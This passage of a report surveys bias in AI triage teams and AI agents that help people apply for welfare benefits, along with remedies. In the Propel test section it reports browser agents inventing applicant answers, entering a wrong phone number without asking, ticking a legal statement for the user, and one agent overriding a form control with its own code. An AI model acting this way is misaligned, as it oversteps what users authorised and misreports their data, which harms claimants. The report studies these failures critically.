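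All 20 combinations use the same 120 cases and the same inserted word, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers report averages and directions without significance tests. Their teams exchanged only decisions, in a fixed format, whereas a hospital's agents might exchange reasons or look up records. Five copies of one model also offer little variety. When the researchers built a team from one agent of each model, sharing a pool, the gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017 during the discussion, lower than for any single-model team that shared a pool. It still favoured the Black versions in all three runs. Mixing models may help, but three runs are too few to be sure.

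### How the gap travels from agent to agent

One case shows how the bias survives discussion. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five Qwen3 agents that read the version with a white patient chose level 3 and kept to it. Of the five that read the version with a Black patient, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two also moved to level 2, which left the two teams' final decisions one level apart.

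Either level is defensible for a feverish man with this history, so the bias appears only when someone compares the two files, which nobody in the system does. The discussion also removed the only sign of the bias, because the two agents that changed their answers had originally given the Black patient the same level as the white one.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the bias at the last step. In one test, they told the final agent to ignore race and other non-clinical attributes. In another, they removed the patient's race from the description it read. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination, and some gaps grew. The final agent still received five decisions from agents that had read the patient's race, and a decision written as a number can carry bias without mentioning race.

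Reading the agents' reasons would not have revealed the unequal treatment either. In another run, agents on two of the models had to explain every decision. The teams treated the Black and white versions differently in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

The researchers then gave every agent a longer instruction, warning that language models can rely on stereotypes and asking for the same decision for any demographic group. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the overall average gap rose from 0.044 to 0.071. The warning about racial disparities may have drawn the models' attention to the label and made them more cautious with Black patients, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

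Removing race from the text that all the agents read eliminates the gap, because both versions are then identical. It did not make the teams less accurate. Removal works when race appears as one word, but real records also contain proxies for it.

Hospitals can detect this kind of bias by applying the counterfactual swap to the whole system. In this method, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-version audit, an auditor runs the complete team on each version of a patient and compares the final decisions. Each run takes 16 calls to the model, so testing two versions of 120 patients three times, to allow for random variation, takes 11,520 calls per team.

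They also found a difference that such an audit would miss. In hub-shaped Qwen3 teams, the gap between men and women in first-round scan requests changed in ten cases, always in men's favour. The final decisions did not differ by sex, so this is a warning sign rather than an unequal outcome. The pattern is also less reliable because the researchers selected those ten cases for having changed.

### A team that reads five versions of one patient

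An ordinary team is given only one version of the patient, so Wang and colleagues built a team in which five agents each read a different version: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled. The agents discuss the case as before, and the final agent reads their decisions and the unlabelled text.

This team makes one decision per patient, so there is no pair of final decisions to compare. The researchers instead measured the gap between the agent reading the Black version and the agent reading the white version at the end of the discussion. In a shared pool, this gap was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' final decisions, but that comparison mixes two different measures. Compared with the ordinary teams' gap at the same stage of the discussion, it was 58% to 94% smaller.

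The other patterns did less well. The ring reduced the gap by 33% to 100%. With the hub, four models improved, but Mistral's gap reversed and grew, favouring the white version. The chain made the gap larger for three of the five models, probably because each agent reads only one other agent's output and the five views are never combined.

A smaller gap inside the team means that two agents ended up agreeing. But agents that read one another's answers tend to agree anyway, as the case of the man with a fever showed, so a smaller gap does not prove that they chose the right level. In one published example, the agents began with three votes for level 4 and two for level 3, and all finished at level 3. Overall accuracy was about the same as for the ordinary teams.

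The final decision is even-handed because the team reads all five versions whoever the patient is, so the patient's own label cannot change the result. This protection comes from the design, not the discussion, and removing the label from every agent's text gives the same protection with less effort. The mixed team might be more useful when race is hard to remove from a record, but someone would then have to write five believable versions of the whole medical record, and the researchers did not test this.

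### Bias that no single member shows

If teams only passed on their members' bias, a hospital could predict a team's bias by testing each model separately and adding up the results. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in finance in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They formed teams of three from ten models and asked them to predict either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The table shows results for three of the teams that predicted income. Each figure is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, and the last column covers two ways of organising the discussion.

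| Team members | Gap of each member | Gap of the team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 and 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 and 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 and 9.9 |

The first team was less fair than any of its members, while the second was fairer than any of its members. Across all the teams, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% of its size for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

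These results are a good reason to test the team as well as its members, but weaker evidence that teams create a new kind of bias. The income test used 488 people, so different answers about fewer than ten of them can change the gap by two points. Madigan and colleagues note that the cost of repeating the simulations limited the study, and random variation could explain some of the differences. The largest increases are also measured relative to the starting gap, and a gap that starts near zero can grow tenfold and still be small. Even a real increase doesn't need a complicated explanation, because in close cases simple voting can enlarge a bias that the members share. The results are not direct evidence about patients or benefit claimants.

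Li, Gao and Wang (2026) report more consistent growth in bias in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. Their agents chose which of three people should get priority, for example for an organ transplant, by assigning a probability to each. The probabilities became more lopsided as answers passed from agent to agent. In a network of GPT-4o-mini agents, a standard measure of inequality roughly doubled. Adding a second model, DeepSeek-R1, slowed the growth but did not stop it. In a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the final choices tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

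The test was designed to provoke such preferences. It made agents choose between people who differed mainly in demographic details, and at least one version of the instructions told the agents to consider age, race and gender. The measure also rises when agents become more certain for any other reason. The results suggest that a chain of agents can turn a weak preference into a firm one, which is a risk if a triage agent treats another agent's guess as evidence. They do not show how often this happens with ordinary patient files.

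In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Jiang and colleagues secretly told some agents to favour female or male students when predicting who would pass a course. In one design with three agents, instructing all of them to favour women shifted Gemini's predictions by 0.366, almost double the 0.188 obtained by adding up the effects of instructing each agent alone. Wu and colleagues describe this as amplification through interaction. In the same test, the combined effect also exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4, but fell below it for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen.

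All these teams shared a bias, a model or an instruction. A team whose members disagree might do better. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Two agents negotiated over intensive care beds, nursing hours and other resources for eight invented patients. One agent followed an ethical theory, and the other was told to put demographic groups before medical need. The researchers conclude that the first agent partly moderated the second.

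The effect seems to have been limited. When the first agent's goal was to help the worst-off patient, its final proposal met an average of 59% of that patient's types of need, while the biased agent's met 6%. The first agent's proposal met 67% when its partner was an ordinary agent, so arguing with a biased one seems to have made its proposal somewhat worse. A hospital that relies on such arguments would also need a rule for deciding which agent's proposal to follow.

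### When one agent reviews the others

In many other systems, some agents make the decision and a separate one checks it. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) tested this arrangement with a simulated disaster in which patients compete for hospital beds. Every patient was matched with another who had the same injuries and story but a different nationality, religion, body type or clue such as a phone brand. In one condition, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated a bed and checked its own decision. In the other, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two reviewed the decisions.

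The single agent treated the twins differently in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%), and the nine-agent pipeline did so in 70 of 1,152 (6.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect of splitting the decision could be anything from a reduction of 2.8 percentage points to an increase of 1.2. Arslan counts every unequal pair as biased but reports no instability floor, so it is unclear how much of either rate is bias.

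Separate reviewers did bring more of the unequal treatment to light. The single agent almost never flagged its own decisions, whereas the reviewers flagged between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on the rule they were checking. How much they caught also depended heavily on their workload. The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of unequal pairs. In the last two columns, the reviewers could check only one decision per turn of the simulation.

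| | No limit on reviews | One review per turn, oldest first | One review per turn, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Caught | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
| Missed | 7 (18.4%) | 14 (43.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |

Busy reviewers were no worse at judging the cases they saw. They caught 18 of the 21 unequal pairs they reviewed (86%), compared with 82% when they had unlimited time. They missed more overall because they never opened a third of the unequal cases. In the care programme, by contrast, doctors reviewed the cases and still corrected very little.

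Changing the order of the queue recovered most of the lost coverage without adding reviewers. In the last column, reviewers started with decisions that ended in a refusal or whose written reason mentioned a protected characteristic. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7%, a statistically significant increase. The share caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase is not statistically significant, so a larger test would have to confirm that the new order finds more bias. The new order also makes other cases wait longer or go unchecked.

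The high catch rates also call for some caution because the study does not report how often the reviewers raised false alarms about discrimination. A reviewer who flags a large share of all decisions will catch many of the unfair ones by chance. The pairs they caught still ended in unequal outcomes, so a flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it. All the results come from one fairly old model and invented disasters.

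A review queue that selects cases mentioning protected characteristics would have missed the unequal decisions that Wang and colleagues studied, because the agents' explanations never mentioned race. Putting refusals first would not have helped much either. The man with a fever got different urgency levels in the two versions of his case, but neither decision was a refusal.

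## Can an agent that works for the applicant widen inequality?

An applicant's agent works for the person who needs help, so its most obvious effect is to reduce inequality. Many people, like the food-aid applicants described earlier, miss out on benefits because of unfinished paperwork. When US states resumed Medicaid eligibility checks after the pandemic, 17 million people lost coverage for procedural reasons, according to Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*. Some may no longer have qualified, but the states ended their coverage without finding out.

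An agent that works for the applicant could widen inequality because it may handle simple households better than complicated ones, and because some people will have a better agent than others. If agencies receive too many applications, they may also make applying harder for everyone, including people who have no agent.

### The burdens an agent can reduce

Researchers divide administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Schmitz and colleagues list agent abilities that could reduce each cost, and the table shows some of them.

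| Cost | What the person has to do | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Find out which benefits exist and whether they qualify | Explain the rules in plain language, compare them with the person's own data, and watch for new entitlements |
| Compliance | Fill in forms, work through websites, collect documents and meet deadlines | Write the answers, operate the website, attach files and track deadlines |
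| Psychological | Explain the case again to each official, wait without news, and deal with refusals | Remember the whole case, check its progress, and make follow-up calls |

Finding out which changes to report is a common learning cost. The father of two in the first section may not know whether he has to tell the food-aid office about an extra shift. Propel, which makes an app for people on food aid, has tested a tool that answers this question in *Using AI tools to help SNAP recipients navigate simplified reporting*. Meeting deadlines is a compliance cost. Californians who miss a periodic report stop receiving food aid, but they can have it restored by filing up to a month late. The tool that Guarino tested in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* helps them find out what went wrong and fix it.

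Software is also available when offices are closed. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) cites Google data in which about half of Americans' AI conversations about government services and civic duties took place outside working hours.

Lower burdens tend to raise service use. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting municipal services in Boston that increased reports by 33%. Similar evidence for AI agents and benefits is still scarce.

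### A test on two food-aid applications

In 2026, Propel used two consumer products that can operate a web browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in the online food-aid applications of California and Florida. The applicant was an invented single woman who lived alone, had no job or income, and paid her $1,000 rent from savings. Propel gave the agents nine facts about her and told them to complete the form without submitting it. Propel used new, top-tier accounts with memory turned off.

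Both agents found the right official website and the right programme, although neither site uses the request's term, "food stamps". They worked out her postcode from the address. ChatGPT stopped to confirm her flat number and uploaded a bank statement. Claude could not upload the statement, but it noticed that the balance differed from the one on the form.

The agents also entered wrong information. The phone number in Propel's instructions accidentally had an extra digit. ChatGPT entered the first ten digits without noticing the problem, and Claude noticed it but did the same instead of asking. Claude also gave contradictory answers about her marital status, though the instructions said she was single and both forms offered that option.

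When Propel had not supplied an answer, the agents usually guessed. Neither had a Social Security number for the woman. ChatGPT wrote that she did not have one and would provide it later, while Claude entered that she had applied for one and was waiting. Propel thinks the agents were trying both to finish the job and to avoid sensitive data, which is plausible, but the test could not confirm it. Both agents also chose paperless communication for her and ticked a box confirming that she had read the programme's Statement of Understanding.

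Neither agent completed the full application within an hour without help. Claude got stuck on a drop-down menu in Florida's application and made the page unresponsive when it tried to get around the problem with its own code, so Propel had to start again. ChatGPT was slow and repeated some steps after clicking in the wrong place.

Propel describes the test as exploratory and not reproducible. The test shows that these mistakes happen but not how often, and it did not compare the agents with people filling in the form alone or with a human helper. Propel also builds software for people on benefits, so it has an interest in its conclusion that these people need specialised agents. But the applicant's situation was about as simple as a food-aid case can be, and most real families' cases would give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

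Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, first published in June 2026, is a newer test that covers advice but not form-filling. It contains 459 food-aid scenarios with marking criteria that policy experts checked, and the published breakdown covers 230 of them. Vals AI ran 12 models with and without web search, and with and without the ability to talk to a simulated claimant. The table shows the models' average scores.

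| | One answer only | Conversation with follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| With web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Asking questions helped about five times as much as searching the web. The agents in Propel's test could have asked questions, which makes their guessing look especially harmful. A simulated claimant probably answers more clearly than a worried person would, so the gain from asking real people may be smaller.

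The best score rose from 68.1% in June to 76.9% in October, when Claude Opus 5 ranked first. But newer models do not always give better advice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tests of browser agents have rewarded guessing. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that one of their own benchmarks counted an agent as failing if it stopped at a page asking for customer details, even when it could continue only by inventing them. They have since corrected the scoring. Developers who use such a score to choose between versions of an agent will tend to choose the one that guesses. It is unknown whether this happened with the products that Propel tested.

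### Who loses when an agent guesses

An agent can safely work out a postcode from an address because the address determines the answer. Most other guesses rely on what is usual, and Propel calls many of them "statistically reasonable". Such guesses are right for typical applicants, so the errors should fall mostly on unusual households. This is an inference, as no study appears to have compared agents' guesses for different kinds of household.

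If an agent never asks about childcare costs and always enters "none", a family with those costs could receive less food aid than it qualifies for, because childcare costs can raise the amount.

| | Typical households | Unusual households |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Have childcare costs | 16 | 60 |
| Share with a wrong entry | 2% | 30% |
| Share with at least one wrong entry after five such guesses | 10% | 83% |

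The unusual households are 15 times as likely as the others to have a wrong entry, though a developer might be satisfied that the agent is right for 924 of the 1,000 applicants, or 92%. The last row assumes five independent guesses with the same error rates, but a family unusual in one respect may be unusual in several, so the errors could be concentrated in fewer families.

Leaving a cost out of an application lowers the benefit, while overlooking a source of income can lead to an overpayment that the family later has to repay. Axios notes that eligible people can be removed from a programme over even a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications. States are also buying tools that search applications for such inconsistencies.

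The Vals AI results offer some indirect support. Models averaged about 55% on questions about income and household composition, compared with 66% on questions about savings and other resources. Families with irregular pay or relatives who move in and out depend most on correct answers about income and household composition. But the benchmark doesn't compare accuracy across families, and only nine of its questions concern resources.

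An agent that guesses may leave an unusual household better or worse off, depending on what the household would have done without it. People make mistakes on forms too, and many give up. A family with a wrong childcare entry gets less than it should, but still more than if it had never applied. The error is harder to excuse, though, when the agent could have prevented it by asking the user one question.

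### When applications surge

An agent that makes applying easier can also affect people who do not use one. Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand for government services that might come from AI use. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using a language model to find and document cases and a person to check them. To count, a case needed:

- a plausible way for AI to make requests to the service cheaper
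- evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation
- a public statement by an official or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI

Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 across 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the cases. Nine services concerned benefits and social protection, and others affected claimants indirectly. Caseloads at some German social courts, where people challenge benefit decisions, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. A few submissions were more than 4,000 pages long.

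Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not prove AI caused the surges. The third criterion is based on what people believe about the cause, and demand also changes with the economy and with policy. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The search also looked only for surges, so it would have missed any services where many people use AI and demand stays flat. Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in many countries would all have to be wrong for AI to have played no part. This is a fair point, but the officials' judgements may not be independent, because officials can easily repeat an explanation they have seen in the news.

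Governments that face a surge can add staff, redesign the service or make applying harder. Making applying harder is the quickest option, and governments chose it in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, so a welfare agency would be more likely to require an in-person appointment or close an online channel. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures mostly deter poorer people and those with less computer experience.

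People without an agent could lose the most if an agency responds to a surge in applications by adding steps. Suppose an application takes six hours by hand and one hour with an agent, and the agency then requires an appointment that takes three hours. Applying now takes nine hours by hand and four with an agent. Someone who can spare eight hours would have applied by hand before the change but will now give up, even though they did nothing to cause the surge. Someone with an agent and the same eight hours will still apply. The appointment therefore reduces demand partly by excluding people who had no help.

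If agents succeed, they could also strain budgets. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending plans on how many people have claimed in the past, which is fewer than the number entitled. If agents helped everyone else to claim, a government might cut the benefit. Schmitz and colleagues say the strain has been moderate so far, but they recommend preparing alternatives such as digital identity and pre-filled forms, because these take too long to introduce once a surge has begun.

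### Who gets a capable agent

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) describe three ways access can be unequal: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A free agent can still be unusable for someone who lacks digital skills or speaks a language it handles badly. Sharp and colleagues expect wealthier people to use premium agents in health care and legal matters. They also point out that people with few other sources of help will depend more on their agent, so its errors and outages will hurt them more.

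Price may matter less than this suggests, at least for advice. Vals AI writes that the people who most need reliable guidance are often the least likely to have access to the best models, many of which require payment. Its own October figures show that cheap models come fairly close:

| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 |
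| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | $0.08 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 67.6% | $0.03 |

MiMo V2.6 Pro scores eight points below the leader at about a fiftieth of the cost. That compares the cost of running the test, not subscription prices. An applicant can use a cheap model only if someone has built a product around it, but a charity or public agency could afford to offer one. Paying more does not guarantee a reliable agent, since Propel's tests used the most expensive accounts and the agents were still not always reliable.

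The UK government plans to provide agents itself. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* announces government trials of agents that would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for the public. National services could use them as soon as 2027.

An agent's usefulness also depends on the websites it has to use. Jordan and colleagues at the World Bank tested chatbots and agents on public services in 166 countries. The chatbots answered questions about 20 services. The agents had one task, to find the official service for obtaining a birth certificate and reach the login page. In every country, the chatbots' guidance scored higher than the agents' average ability to reach the service, by a mean of 2.4 points out of 10. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little.

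The gap was about the same in rich and poor countries. It was widest in Saudi Arabia and South Africa and narrowest in Ivory Coast, which suggests that how a government builds its website matters more than the country's wealth. Scores also varied by model, and when agents read a site's underlying code, the best and worst of four models differed by an average of 2.6 points for the same country. The comparison is limited because the agents rated their own experience, with another model checking their logs, and the study covered only one service per country.

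Jordan and colleagues note that when a website blocks an agent, the user learns only that the task did not finish, not why. A confident applicant will then apply by hand or phone the office, but someone who used an agent because the website was too difficult may conclude that they cannot apply.

### A weaker agent against a stronger one

Some applicants' agents will have to deal with an institution's agent, for instance when a patient disputes an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Bargaining experiments suggest that the side with the weaker model does worse.

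Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market in which agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. The company ran four versions at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or by the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results.

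The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That group is too small to show whether people can tell the difference when they see the results side by side, and a claimant would have only one result to look at.

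*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar advantage in simulated purchases, where models with more parameters got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

These results apply only partly to health care and welfare. Rules set the amount of a food-aid payment, so a better agent cannot bargain for more, but it can find a deduction that a weaker one misses. Appeals and insurance disputes are closer to bargaining, because the outcome depends on how well each side argues. None of these experiments tested such a case, and the participants in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues.

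*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that others have proposed: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that each one deals only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability makes sense in a market with many traders, but it would not help a patient, who cannot take a dispute to a different insurer. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than today's inequality. A patient with no agent already faces the insurer's staff and software alone, so even a mediocre agent may narrow the gap.

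### Rules for agents that manage benefits

An early attempt to automate applications failed partly because nobody had agreed on any rules. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* describes how TurboTax, a US tax program, began submitting food-aid applications for its users in 2015. Its maker, Intuit, named itself as each applicant's authorised representative and faxed the forms without coordinating with the states. Some forms contained only special characters when they arrived. Intuit shut the system down by 30 January that year.

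Propel looks to the rules for human helpers for a better model. US programmes let assisters explain the rules and prepare applications without taking on legal liability. Tax preparers are liable for what they submit, and authorised representatives act fully in the applicant's place. Since software cannot bear liability under US law, Propel concludes that agents should work as assisters. It is developing a public standard with four starting principles:

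1. Identify applications that an agent helped to prepare, and track what happens to them.
2. Assist, but do not sign. An agent should not tick a legal statement unless the user also sees the full text.
3. Keep users in control of their accounts. They can withdraw the agent's access at any time and still manage their case.
4. Let users review any information that could affect their eligibility or the amount they receive.

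Both agents in Propel's test ticked the legal statement, so neither followed the second principle as things stood.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents do not reveal by default that they are AI, so identifying them would require a change in common practice. ChatGPT Agent does digitally sign each request it sends to a website, according to the index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. A label would let an agency check whether it refuses AI-assisted applicants more often, but the agency could also use it to delay or block them. Propel has not yet settled whether AI-assisted cases should get the same treatment as those with a human helper.

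DemocracySpot, a blog on digital government, suggests modeling consent on open banking. In many countries, companies on an approved list can ask customers for permission to manage their bank accounts. A similar list for public services would give claimants some protection from exploitative agents, which the blog predicts will appear whether or not governments act.

Awadallah and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, have turned the handover to the user into a procedure. Their browser agent, Fara-1.5, learned from examples that a checking program had screened for three things:

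- whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, such as submitting a form
- whether the user has given all the details of the task
- whether the user has supplied the personal information that the form requires

If information is missing, the agent should fill in what it knows and ask for the rest. The researchers discarded training examples in which an agent went past such a point without approval. For the applicant in Propel's test, an agent following this procedure would ask for the Social Security number and stop before submission. It might not catch the phone number, which was present but wrong.

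It is unclear how reliably Fara-1.5 asks real people questions, because the published tests had no user. Instead, a program answered each question with a standard instruction to continue without inventing anything. Designers also have to decide what an agent should do when the user does not reply. The AI Agent Index reports that ChatGPT Agent can in some cases continue without an answer, which is convenient for shopping but risky when the missing answer is a claimant's income.

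Asking and reviewing have a cost of their own, because they return some of the burden to the applicant. A simple rule is to ask when:

chance that the guess is wrong × harm of a wrong answer > burden of the question

The agent may not need to ask someone who uses email every day whether they prefer email to letters, but it should nearly always ask about income and household members. It also has to estimate the chance of error for each applicant, because an average across all applicants would understate the risk for unusual households.

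Having applicants review an agent's work protects only those who can understand what they are reviewing. A claimant who struggles with the language of the form may approve a wrong entry as readily as a correct one. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that California is testing, which caseworkers use with their clients. Because a trained person stays involved, clients do not need their own agent or the skill to supervise one. Local social workers have given good early feedback, but it does not show whether their clients' applications became more accurate.

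## Which remedies reduce unequal outcomes?

Two of the remedies described so far change how a model learns. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the training target, and Amsterdam reweighted its past cases. A hospital or welfare agency that buys a finished language model can usually do neither. It can still change the model's instructions, remove details from the files given to the model, ask staff to review the output, and check the results after launch. If the model is open, engineers can also edit its internal workings.

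### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt asking the model to ignore race and sex. It worked well in early tests on short, simple cases. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether it still works when the prompt is more like one a real employer would use. Models screened real résumés under names that suggested the candidate's race and sex, and each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. When the prompt contained little else, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

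The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. The anti-bias instructions stayed the same, but the gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

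The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the company's language about diversity made little difference to the gaps. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity.

Later tests in other fields had mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice for people in India, found that a fairness instruction reduced bias in most models when the questions were in English. The largest drop was from 46.8 to 34.9 points on the study's scale, but the instruction made one model, GLM 5.1, clearly more biased. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which used real mortgage applications, none of the instructions reduced disparities in all four models, and some increased them. When told to disregard the make-up of the neighbourhood, one model began to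 cite credit history more often against applicants from minority areas.

In medicine, an instruction about equity can change what a model writes about the patient. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) tested 47 models on 2,000 exam questions with and without such an instruction. The instruction raised the share of answers that added a demographic detail that was not in the question from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions were harmless remarks about populations, but in 2.4% of answers the added detail changed the model's choice, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a 40-year-old woman's thyroid disease without the instruction. With it, the model considered rates among Black and Hispanic women, though the question gave no ethnicity, and chose a different disease.

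Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%. The study measured correct answers, not gaps between groups, so the instruction might still have made treatment more equal. But Wang and colleagues did measure such a gap in their triage teams, and it grew after a warning about stereotypes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is no safer in triage. When Young and Matthews tried it, four of their five models changed more decisions when the patient's sex was swapped, and all five agreed less with the nurses.

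### Removing details from the file

Young and Matthews had better results when they deleted the patient's name, age and sex. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its instability floor of 0.4%, and its agreement with the nurses fell by only 2.3%. Like the result from Wang and colleagues' triage teams, this one is less impressive than it looks, because deletion makes the two versions of a case almost identical but leaves proxies for the deleted details in place.

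Deleting age is a poor option because doctors need it to judge many complaints. When the researchers kept it, DeepSeek still gave women the lower urgency rating 1.25 times as often as men. They attribute this to age, alone or combined with clinical details. But both versions of a case give the same age, so chance may have contributed.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks propose a more technical remedy. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that activations lie further along it for men than for women, or the reverse. The method finds the directions for race and sex and removes the differences along them:

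1. Run the model on short invented cases that mention or imply the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that a few very large ones do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
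4. While the model is making real decisions, move every activation v to that midpoint and leave everything else about it unchanged.

The last step uses this formula, in which v · u is the activation's position along the direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the average position is 9 for white candidates and 5 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 7. A résumé with the name Emily might be at 8.6, and the same résumé with the name Lakisha at 5.2. The edit moves both to 7, so later layers receive the same value for both along this direction, although traces of race may remain in other directions. The researchers make this edit at every layer and for every piece of text, and do the same for sex.

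A simpler version sets the position to zero. That worked for two of the models, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because zero is too far from the values they normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, the hiring gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5. The edit also worked on anonymous résumés where the only clue to race was a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The invented cases used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges, so this is good evidence that the edit acts on something close to race and not just on names. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

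The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. A hospital that uses a commercial model through the vendor's servers would depend on the vendor to apply it. The tests also covered only hiring, and only differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Karvonen and Marks cite another team's earlier attempt, which removed about half of the racial bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

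### Clinical tests of internal edits

No published study appears to have repeated this method on clinical decisions. The closest test is Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features. In two small Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to the words "African American" but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

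Turning this feature up made the models treat a patient as Black. It also raised the share of patients they judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so the feature is useful for detecting bias that doesn't appear in them.

Turning the feature off worked well on the simple task of inventing patients with cocaine abuse. The smaller model originally made 88% of these patients Black. An anti-bias instruction reduced this to 64%, and turning the feature off reduced it to 46%. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) had also altered the race and sex of invented patients by changing activations.

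The edit did much less on realistic tasks, in which the models looked for signs of a condition in hospital notes or decided whether to offer pain relief. Switching off all the race features had no effect in three of five tests and slightly reduced the racial gap in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five. In the fifth, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to infer cocaine abuse in white patients.

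This is the opposite of the result in hiring, where editing the model reduced bias more than instructions did. The difference in methods could explain this, since Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few features, mostly in one layer, while Karvonen and Marks shifted whole directions in every layer. Ahsan and Wallace suggest another explanation, that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in real notes. If so, a stronger edit might reduce bias but also remove medical information. Editing out sex would certainly remove some, because a triage agent that cannot represent a patient's sex cannot properly consider an ectopic pregnancy.

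### The Allegheny child-protection score

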